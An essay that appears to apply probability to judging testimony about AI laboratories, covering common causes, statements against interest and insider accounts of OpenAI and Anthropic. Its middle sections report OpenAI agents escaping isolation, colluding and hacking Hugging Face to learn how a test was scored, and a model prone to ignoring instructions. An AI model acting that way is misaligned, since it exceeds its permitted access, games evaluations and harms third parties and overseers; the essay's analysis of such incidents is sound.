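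The surveyor then telephones 100 of the 300, again with garbling, and 80 of them answer. Among these, the estimated share is 35%, which suggests that the people who ignored the first request were more fearful. Because the surveyor picked the 100 at random, their answers represent the whole 300, and only the equivalent of 60 people out of 1,000 remains unknown. The range narrows to 26% to 32%, with a sampling error of about five points on each side. That would be precise enough to refute both a critic who claims that most staff are afraid to speak and an executive who claims that hardly any are.

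## When speakers with different motives agree

Suppose a laboratory's competitor, a researcher who quit in protest and a former employee who left on good terms all call the laboratory careless. Most readers would find this more convincing than the same complaint from three angry former colleagues. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. These speakers want different things.
2. A shared motive therefore cannot explain why they agree.
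3. The likeliest remaining explanation is that the claim is true.

The second step can fail because people with different aims may still gain from the same claim. A competitor hoping for customers and a plaintiff hoping for damages both benefit if the public thinks a laboratory is careless. The third step fails more often, since people can agree for reasons unrelated to their aims; all three speakers may, for example, have read the same article.

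Agreement counts in full only if the accounts are conditionally independent, which means that once the truth of the claim is known, knowing one account does not help predict another. To test this, a reader can imagine that the laboratory is careful and that the competitor has wrongly called it careless. If the researcher is then more likely to make the same mistake, the accounts are not independent. Each speaker must also be more likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false, because any number of speakers who would make it either way add no evidence.

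When both conditions hold, the likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the laboratory is careless (odds of 1 to 4), and each account has a ratio of 3.

| How the three speakers know | Combined ratio | Probability that the laboratory is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Each found out separately | 27 | 87% |
| Two of them rely on one source | 9 | 69% |
| All three repeat one source | 3 | 43% |

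The three accounts might read exactly the same in every row.

Agreement among speakers with different motives is stronger evidence because a shared motive is less likely to explain it. Suppose each of three speakers would normally make a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a shared motive makes all three say it regardless, and a separate 5% chance that a shared source does. Their agreement is then only 2.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ruling out the shared motive raises this ratio to 4.4, and ruling out the shared source as well raises it to 27.

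### Common causes that motives do not reveal

AI safety researchers at rival companies may be old friends who worry about the same things. If one hears a rumor, the others may soon believe it.

A journalist can also create agreement. If she asks ten people "When did safety start to slip?" and prints only the answers that fit her story, her readers see people with different jobs and grievances saying much the same thing. An earlier article can also lead people to give similar accounts, particularly former employees, who often learn about recent events at the company from the news. A lawyer who prepares statements for three plaintiffs may use similar wording in each and leave out the details on which the plaintiffs disagree.

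Several of the warnings that came out of AI companies in 2026 had a common cause, the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The hack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who then issued dire warnings, according to KJZZ. The employees' open letter on pacing AI development also followed the hack. It used the term "pacing", which Jasmine Wang had coined, according to the letter she and two colleagues wrote after OpenAI dismissed them. Two of the three had helped investigate the hack. These people had different employers and different complaints, and their judgments about the hack may all be sound, but a reader should still count the hack only once.

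A reader can check whether the accounts share a source. An account recorded before the others became public can't be a copy of them. A detail that appears in only one account suggests that the speaker had separate access to information, especially if a document later confirms it.

Shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying. Suppose independent witnesses each get the date of a meeting wrong 10% of the time, and there are five equally plausible wrong dates. Two of them would give the same wrong date 0.2% of the time. If one had copied the date from the other, they would give the same wrong date 10% of the time, so a shared wrong date is 50 times as likely with copying as without it.

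### When unanimity weakens a case

A small chance of a common cause matters more as the number of witnesses grows. Suppose again that each witness makes the claim with a probability of 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, but that there is a 1% chance that something makes all of them say it regardless. If n witnesses have all made the claim, the likelihood ratio is

(0.99 × 0.6^n + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.2^n + 0.01)

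| Witnesses, all in agreement | Ratio with no common cause | Ratio with a 1% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.6 |

Ten independent witnesses would all make a true claim only about 0.6% of the time, because each stays silent or disagrees 40% of the time. When all ten agree, the common cause is therefore a more likely explanation than the truth, even though it was improbable at first. A reader who initially gave the claim a 20% chance of being true would give it 76% after three witnesses agreed, but only 29% after ten.

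Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect in police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that 90% of witnesses then pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Starting from 50%, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

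The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this result. It used 23 judges for most capital cases and acquitted a defendant whom all of them found guilty. The Talmud instead bases the rule on the court's duty to postpone sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule still has a sound statistical basis, though they note that judges talk to one another, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

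A dissenter can therefore strengthen the majority's case. In the example with ten witnesses, suppose the common cause makes each of them 95% likely, rather than certain, to make the claim. If all ten make it, the ratio is about 2. If nine make it and one denies it, the ratio is about 14, because a common cause that strong would probably have affected the tenth witness too.

These calculations assume that the reader hears from every witness. A staff survey could meet that assumption. If all 50 members of a team tell their manager in a survey that safety always comes first, the reader has reason to suspect that something made them say so. A newspaper story rarely meets the assumption, because a reporter looking for ten critics could find them at almost any large laboratory. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about the laboratory's safety culture.

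Gunn and colleagues point out that a large enough number of unanimous accounts will eventually raise confidence again, provided that witnesses affected by a common cause are still slightly more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false. Few stories about laboratories have that many witnesses.

### When variety does not help

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, agreement between independent lines of evidence supports a claim more than repetition of a single line does. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* showed that the thesis can fail even when the sources are fully independent.

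In their model, a source either always tells the truth or is a randomizer, which says "yes" with some fixed probability a whatever the facts are. The reader does not know which kind it is, but gives it a probability r of being truthful. Getting one "yes" from each of two such sources is better than getting two from the same source only if

(1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1/2

If r is 20% and a is 10%, the left side is 0.72, so the condition fails. Two "yes" answers from one source have a likelihood ratio of 26, compared with about 12 for one "yes" from each of two sources. A randomizer would say "yes" twice only 1% of the time, so a source that does so is probably truthful. If randomizers said "yes" 60% of the time, two "yes" answers from one source would be weaker evidence, and two sources would be slightly better than one, with a ratio of 2.0 instead of 1.7.

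Treating unreliable sources as random may be fair for faulty instruments, but it fits people poorly because a liar can remember his earlier statements. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead treated unreliable sources as systematically biased. He found that the thesis then holds, but that it can fail again when sources can be partly independent. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, conclude that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability.

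When people talk about their employers, their errors are usually better explained by bias than by chance. If an angry former employee is unreliable, he will probably err in the same direction at every interview, so a second person who had separate access to the facts is more useful than a second interview with him.

Bovens and Hartmann also show that a second confirmation from the same source, about a different matter, can lower confidence in the general claim. Suppose a reporter hears two rumors, each of which would be true at 30% of careless laboratories and 10% of careful ones. She takes them to an insider who is equally likely to be truthful or to confirm 90% of what he is asked, regardless of whether it is true. His first confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of the laboratory being careless. When he confirms the second rumor too, the ratio for both together falls to 1.1,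 because he now seems more likely to be confirming rumors regardless of their truth.

The reporter could test him on facts she already knows, which Bovens and Hartmann call calibration. Suppose she gives a source a 20% chance of being truthful, and thinks he would otherwise confirm things half the time. If he correctly confirms two facts that she has documents for, his chance of being truthful rises to 50%. His next confirmation, about something she can't check, then has a ratio of 3 instead of 1.5. (She should also ask about something she knows to be false.)

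### Accusers who wait for one another

Accounts can become uninformative even when the speakers have never met, if each cares whether somebody else will speak. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model a person in power, such as a manager, who can commit an offense against each of two employees. Each employee knows only about their own case, and both decide at the same time whether to accuse the manager. An accuser risks retaliation if the manager is not convicted. Some employees also have private reasons to want him convicted or acquitted. A judge convicts him if the accusations make it likely enough that he committed at least one offense.

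In this model, when the punishment is severe, the judge convicts the manager only if both employees accuse him. If one accusation were enough, the manager would not risk any offense, so accusations would come only from people with grudges, and the judge would have no reason to believe them. The manager responds to the two-accusation rule by committing at most one offense.

This leaves the real victim with little reason to speak. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the manager has wronged one of the two employees, with each equally likely to be the victim. The victim knows that the other employee has not been wronged, and so expects little support, while an employee who has not been wronged thinks there is a 43% chance that the other has. An enemy of an innocent manager therefore has more reason to expect a second accusation than a real victim does.

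As the punishment increases, the likelihood ratio of even two accusations falls toward 1, and the probability that the manager commits an offense rises toward the level of certainty the judge requires to convict. With only one potential witness, by contrast, a severe punishment makes an accusation highly informative and offenses rare. Adding more potential witnesses makes the problem worse, because all of them must then accuse the manager, and their accusations together carry less information.

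If the judge considers each accusation separately and asks whether any specific offense is likely enough to convict, an employee no longer depends on a colleague's support, and accusations become informative again. But this rule can be hard to defend afterwards. With a threshold of 50%, the judge would convict a manager who was 51% likely to have wronged one particular person, but acquit a manager who was 99% likely to have wronged exactly one of two people, with a 49.5% chance for each.

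A moderate punishment can also help, because one accusation may then be enough. Fewer managers offend, but those who do tend to commit several offenses. An earlier version, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), suggested rewarding an employee who is the only accuser. The reward would offset the harm from retaliation, but it could be expensive and open to collusion.

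The model fits one manager's misconduct better than it fits safety culture. A laboratory that habitually rushes its tests probably does not limit itself to one rushed test per potential witness. Its employees may still wait for one another if a newspaper will not publish without a second source or if nobody wants to be the only name on a letter. An outsider who says "I'll believe it when more people come forward" gives each employee another reason to wait. Outsiders would do better to judge each specific claim on its own evidence.

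### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that would hurt the speaker if people believed it. It is usually more informative than a convenient statement because people rarely make it when it is false. Suppose executives at 98% of careful laboratories and 95% of careless ones say that safety comes first. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a reader learns almost nothing from hearing it. Now suppose an executive who ignored a warning would admit it 20% of the time, and one who didn't would falsely admit it 0.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the admission is 40.

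The table lists typical motives of people who speak about a laboratory, with an example of a statement that a person with each motive would have reason to avoid.

| Speaker | What the speaker may want | Statement against that interest |
|---|---|---|
| Litigant | Damages or a court order | The laboratory handled an incident well |
| Competitor | Customers, recruits or favorable rules | The laboratory's safeguards are better than ours |
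| Departing critic | Vindication, or support for a new project | My managers took my warnings seriously |
| Contented leaver | Valuable shares and good references | We released a model without a required test |
| Current employee | Pay, promotion and a quiet life | My team hides problems from the board |
| Executive | The trust of customers, investors and regulators | We saw the warning and did not act |

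These are only tendencies, and a speaker can belong to more than one group. A departing critic who still owns shares in the laboratory loses money if his criticism lowers their price. A newspaper can also be a litigant. In September 2026, The Indian Express republished a New York Times article critical of OpenAI as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The article disclosed that the Times was suing the company over copyright.

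An admission can also harm the speaker less than it seems to. A company may confess to a small fault to distract from a large one, or because a journalist is about to publish it anyway. An executive who calls a new model frighteningly powerful may be warning the public and advertising to investors at the same time. An admission is usually good evidence that things were at least as bad as the speaker says, but it does little to show that they weren't worse.

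Agreement between opponents is weak evidence of a company's safety culture when neither side gives anything up by agreeing. After OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, they urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, according to KJZZ. Wang replied on X, "Let's see how that pans out." The memo doesn't show that OpenAI is careful, because a careless company could also have written it.

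### Agreement about the Hugging Face hack

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 is a useful test because four organizations with different interests agree that it happened.

| Organization | Interest | Where its information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the victim | Looking secure to its users | Its own logs |
| OpenAI, whose agents did it | Looking careful | Its own records, and in part the outside investigation |
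| METR, an AI evaluator | A name for independence, and companies' cooperation | Records that OpenAI provided |
| Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit | Much the same as METR's | The same records |

Hugging Face spoke first, reporting in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal data. The company had reconstructed the events from more than 17,000 log entries but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, according to Fortune (2026). On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

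Hugging Face disclosed the hack before OpenAI had given an account, so it could not have copied one. The disclosure may have prompted OpenAI to search its records, but those records already existed, and nobody had written them to support Hugging Face's story. Both companies also spoke against their own interests, Hugging Face by admitting that intruders had got in and OpenAI by taking the blame. Either account would have been strong evidence alone, and together they make it almost certain that the hack happened.

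METR and Redwood add less to that particular conclusion than their names suggest. They wrote one joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, all from OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

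Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. Readers can believe this disclosure because independent investigators would rather not have to make it. It suggests that the report is more likely to be too gentle with OpenAI than too harsh.

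Two reports that rely on the same records can omit the same problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI holds a damaging record, and that each report would mention it 80% of the time if its team saw it. If the teams worked independently and saw everything, both reports would omit it only 4% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that the record is missing from the files both teams used, that figure rises to about 33%, so two reports that omit a problem are hardly more reassuring than one.

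The investigators' tools could also have made the same mistake repeatedly. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI models to analyze much of it. METR's chief scientist told the Times, in the article that The Indian Express republished, that these models were similar to those involved in the hack and were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. He called the AI analysis "very credulous". Agreement among a hundred such analyses would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent readers.

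### Disagreement about what the hack says of the culture

The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test. In August, Wijk and colleagues, who had seen the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

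The most important evidence about OpenAI's culture concerns the weeks before the hack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Both articles, like Fortune's, are based on OpenAI's technical report and quote the same sentence from it, so they count as one account. The outside investigators can't confirm much of it, because May fell outside the dates OpenAI gave them and nearly all the agent activity records they reviewed were from July 7 or later.

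OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is against its interest, so it is good evidence that they occurred. It is much less clear what they show about the company. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A summary OpenAI published the same day says they "should" have. The first wording is compatible with a reasonable decision that turned out badly, while the second is an admission of a mistake. OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

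Others who accept the same facts draw different conclusions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" in OpenAI's report, especially about decision making and safety culture. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the Times that the outside investigation had arguably not covered the most important parts. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was outside the investigation's scope, probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the hack "a major warning shot", which is a judgment more about AI than about OpenAI's habits.

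People who agree on what the terms of the investigation were still judge them differently. The Times described watchdogs on a short leash. Wijk and colleagues describe the same limits on dates and publication, but thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. The Times is suing OpenAI and METR needs companies to cooperate with it, so each had a reason to lean the way it did. Both can be right, since six days of restricted access is more than outsiders usually get but less than a full inquiry would need. METR itself has said a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

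The joint report by METR and Redwood does not settle what the laboratory's safety culture is like, because the investigators studied the agents, not the staff who supervised them. Suppose on-call staff would let a test continue after such an alert 60% of the time at a careless laboratory and 20% at a careful one. The June decision to let the test continue then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of "careless". The ratio stays at 3 no matter how many organizations confirm the hack, because they have not examined any other decision about an alert.

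According to an earlier report, two employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast. This account came from the press rather than OpenAI's technical report, and it concerns a second decision, made by managers rather than on-call staff. If it is accurate, a reader can learn more about OpenAI's culture from it than from another confirmation of the hack. A reader would learn still more from OpenAI's records of other alerts, including those after which staff did stop a test.

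## Testing claims about OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned that week. A month earlier, Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a warning about both companies. These were the two fullest insider accounts that autumn. Readers could draw three claims from them and from earlier critics: that launch schedules at OpenAI crowd out safety work, that OpenAI's culture is broken, and that its culture is worse than Anthropic's.

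### What David Robinson saw and what he inferred

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as neither a data scientist nor a programmer. His team learned from the technical staff what a model could do and what might go wrong, then explained it to the public. He could see how OpenAI prepared a launch, but he probably relied on others to judge whether a particular test was any good.

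Some of the essay is direct observation. Robinson watched the company go from one launch to the next in what he called "perpetual sprints". He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never encountered a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes that passage in full.

Much of the rest is inference. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" that will become more serious as models become more capable. He wanted laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

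David Robinson's accusation is narrower than the headline of WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). In the transcript, he told NPR that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, and that AI now needed much more care than it had even a few months earlier. OpenAI's habits could have stayed the same while its models came to need more care. He also said on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast, that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and that this was not for lack of effort or resources. A laboratory with excellent habits would face the same problem, so the lack of a solution is not evidence of a bad culture, although a decision to keep building more capable models without one might be.

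OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. In the passages that news outlets quoted, OpenAI did not dispute Robinson's claims about the pace of launches or the missing expertise.

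Robinson is credible partly because he led the writing of the safety reports, so the criticism reflects on his own work. He also described his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices", in a passage that Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* reproduces. According to Talking Points Memo, he joined in 2023 skeptical of both AI enthusiasts and doomsayers, so he probably had not already made up his mind. Its writer also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of his colleagues' assumptions. If so, part of his alarm would come from the people around him rather than from anything he saw at a launch.

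### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two people still at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said: Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team and said he was writing in a personal capacity. The table sorts Coxon's claims by subject.

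| Coxon's claim | Subject | Support that Nolan reports from the two |
|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | The technology | Both said AI could cause human extinction |
| Companies are racing to build superintelligence | The industry | Marks cited commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals |
| OpenAI's staff have not absorbed what is at stake | OpenAI's culture | None |
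| Anthropic's staff understand the risks but feel they must get there first | Anthropic's culture | Partial, since both said developers take the risk seriously |
| "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Both companies' conduct | None in those terms |

Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Agreeing with Coxon about the danger probably did him little harm, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the laboratory most concerned with safety. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That is much more awkward for an employee to admit when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is better evidence.

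The remarks Nolan quotes from Hubinger and Marks are evidence about the state of the science and the company's strategy, but in them neither man described what happens at Anthropic when a test fails or a colleague asks for more time. People with no inside knowledge of Anthropic had already given similar estimates of the danger. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

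Some news coverage attributed employees' personal views to their companies. Financial Express wrote that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within the next decade, but the estimate appears to be Hubinger's own.

Coxon's one direct criticism of how Anthropic works was that it and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety, according to the Associated Press report in ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently announced steps to put safety first whenever it conflicted with speed. A decision with a known date in which managers chose speed over safety would be strong evidence against Anthropic's statement, but neither Nolan nor the Associated Press reports one from Coxon.

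Marks also made a claim about the people who haven't spoken: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He leads a team, so he may well know, but he presumably talks most to people who work on safety. A staff survey that reported results by seniority could test his claim.

### Whether launches crowd out safety work at OpenAI

A launch schedule crowds out safety work if staff skip, shorten or weaken checks they would have done properly with more time. Four groups of insiders have described something like this at OpenAI.

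| Who said it | When it became public | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, co-head of the superalignment team | May 2024 | His team's work and his disputes with leaders |
| Eight people familiar with testing | April 2025 | Tests of flagship models |
| Two employees who warned executives | September 2026 | Monitoring of models in testing |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | Safety reports for 12 launches |

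Fortune (2024) reported that Leike left after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". The eight people made a more specific claim, telling the Financial Times that safety evaluations had shrunk from months to days. AIWI adds that testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month window, and that some tests used earlier versions of a model instead of the one OpenAI released.

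OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI thus admitted that testing took less time, so the evidence for the reduction does not depend on the anonymous sources. The two sides disagree about whether the shorter tests are as good. Testers who needed two months to find a problem would have to work about 12 times as fast to find it in five days. Automation might make that possible for a list of known questions, but it seems less likely to help with a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

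The eight may not represent everyone who tests models, but this claim is about launches, not staff opinion. If schedules weakened the checks on at least one of Robinson's 12 launches, the share affected is between 8% and 100%. Robinson oversaw all 12 reports, so he could narrow that range by himself by saying which launches went out with checks missing. Without such a list, the other testers' silence does not narrow the range.

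The four accounts are partly independent. They concern different episodes over more than two years, so the later speakers can't have copied the events from the earlier ones. But Robinson worked at OpenAI throughout and knew what the others had said, since he wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". Their impressions may have influenced his general impression.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year and had no complaint, also described the pace. He wrote proudly in his 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI* that his team took Codex, a coding agent, from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. A shared grievance can't explain why he and Robinson agree about the speed. But a fast launch is not necessarily careless, and a new product built on an existing model may need fewer checks than a new model.

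OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. In September it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. It also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports a new system for catching misbehaving agents faster and a rule requiring engineers to use tougher guardrails in tests.

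Canceling a flagship model costs a company far more than saying that safety comes first. Suppose that a laboratory that usually puts its schedule first would cancel after results like these 30% of the time, and one that usually puts safety first would do so 90% of the time. The cancellation is then three times as likely at the second kind of laboratory. But OpenAI made the decision a few weeks after reports on how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. If that pressure would have made even a schedule-driven laboratory cancel 75% of the time, the cancellation is only 1.2 times as likely at a laboratory that puts safety first.

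The pauses also had limits. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In September it went ahead with its annual developer conference, where it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an updated version of a different model. A company can do both safely, so neither proves haste, but a reader who treats the pauses as evidence of care should also consider the restarts.

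The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for testing some flagship models by April 2025, and people close to the work thought the checks suffered. If the press account is right, executives also cited the need to ship on time as a reason for their approach to monitoring in 2026. The schedule does not always take priority, since Astra's successor did not launch as planned, but nobody outside the company can say how often it does. OpenAI could answer most of that question by publishing, for each of the 12 launches, when testing began and ended, which version testers used and which planned tests they did not finish.

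### Whether OpenAI's culture is "broken"

People who call a culture broken may mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

Robinson mainly means that OpenAI finds out what is wrong with its systems by releasing them. Hardly anyone disputes this description, since the company itself calls the practice "iterative deployment". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that he regretted helping to spread the term, and objected to releasing products with known flaws when this teaches nobody anything new. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if models have now become too dangerous to scale much further, the world will have learned this through that process.

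Robinson and roon disagree mainly about what the next serious failure will be like. If a company can notice it, repair it and learn from it, roon's defense is reasonable, but if nobody can reverse it, Robinson is right that OpenAI needs to get things right the first time. More testimony from inside OpenAI about its habits won't show which kind of failure to expect.

A second meaning is that the company lacks the professional safety engineering that is standard at airlines and nuclear plants. Robinson's remark that he never met anyone from those fields helps test this. Suppose he had learned the backgrounds of 500 of his 4,500 colleagues, picked at random. If five of the 4,500 had worked in such a field, there is about a 55% chance that he would have met none of them. If 50 had, the chance is about 0.3%. His experience is therefore good evidence that such people were rare at OpenAI, but weak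 evidence that there were none. Because he worked in safety, where one would expect to find them, the evidence is probably somewhat stronger than it would be from a random sample of colleagues.

OpenAI could easily correct Robinson if he were wrong about how many former aviation or nuclear safety engineers it employs. It has little reason to keep that number secret, so its silence is stronger evidence than an employee's would be. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, also agreed with Robinson in public, writing that the core of the critique was "substantial and correct" and describing Robinson as sober and thoughtful. A current employee gains little by endorsing such an essay, so his agreement carries weight. But Achiam was writing about the whole field and said that every organization needed to improve, without saying that OpenAI's culture was broken.

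A third meaning is that staff neglect hazards or can't speak about them, and the testimony on this is mixed. French-Owen wrote that safety was a bigger part of OpenAI than outside criticism might suggest. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and fewer on AI systems that seek power. OpenAI's research leaders said in October that safety debates there were daily and "often spirited and highly critical", according to Financial Express. Both accounts would be expected to be favorable, since French-Owen left on good terms and the research leaders were defending the dismissal of three safety researchers.

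One of those researchers, Tomek Korbak, provided better evidence before he lost his job. "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," he wrote on September 11, adding that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. A dissatisfied employee had no reason to invent praise for his freedom to complain. The day before, his colleague Mikita Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. So in early September, staff could criticize both the company and the technology under their own names. Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed both men, for disputed reasons, and Korbak's compliment is now weak evidence of how free his former colleagues feel.

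Robinson and French-Owen could both be right. They left more than a year apart, and Robinson handled safety reports while French-Owen built a product. Selection may also have exaggerated the contrast, because editors prefer protests to contented accounts. French-Owen published on his own website, so he didn't need an editor's interest, but he too chose to write.

Public records provide a little evidence that does not depend on employees' willingness to criticize. In April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela announced on LinkedIn that he was no longer OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for preventing catastrophic risks, and had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. He sounded delighted with his new job, so he is not one of the critics. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that OpenAI had moved his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to other work less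 than a year before, also without a public announcement. A spokesperson said that the company had put all safety governance under one advisory group with rotating leadership and had spread preparedness work across several teams. Two changes at the top in nine months are consistent with either neglect of catastrophic risk or a good-faith reorganization.

Nobody has published a survey of what the rest of the staff think. If we knew only that 20 current employees shared Robinson's view, the proportion of staff who agree could be anywhere from less than 0.5% to nearly 100%. Even an exact figure would settle the claim only in its third meaning. If 80% of employees considered the company careful, Robinson could still be right that it lacks people who know how to run a dangerous plant.

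The accounts support the claim that OpenAI depended heavily on fixing problems after they appeared, and that it had few if any people from industries where problems must be prevented in advance. A well-placed insider considered this inadequate for current models, and at least one colleague who stayed at OpenAI largely agreed. The accounts are not enough to conclude that most of OpenAI's teams or employees neglect hazards.

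### Why counting critics does not rank laboratories

AIWI attributes six of its 16 anonymous cases to OpenAI, five to xAI and one to Anthropic. A reader might conclude that OpenAI and xAI are about equally bad and that Anthropic is much better.

OpenAI's larger size explains part of the difference. The cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and near the end of that period OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and Anthropic about 2,300. OpenAI's rate per employee is therefore about three times Anthropic's, rather than six. If cases arose in proportion to headcount, OpenAI would still have at least six of the seven about 25% of the time, so chance could explain the rest of the difference.

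Press attention, freedom to speak and hiring also affect the count. Reporters look hardest at the best-known company, whose name attracts readers. Employees talk more when they fear their managers less. A laboratory that hires many people who worry about AI has more potential critics. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the last two factors give the more careful laboratory five times as many critics.

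| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Releases without a required test | 2 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Employees hired with a strong interest in safety | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of those, troubled by the missing tests | 200 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| Of those, willing to speak publicly | 10 (5%) | 2 (2.5%) |

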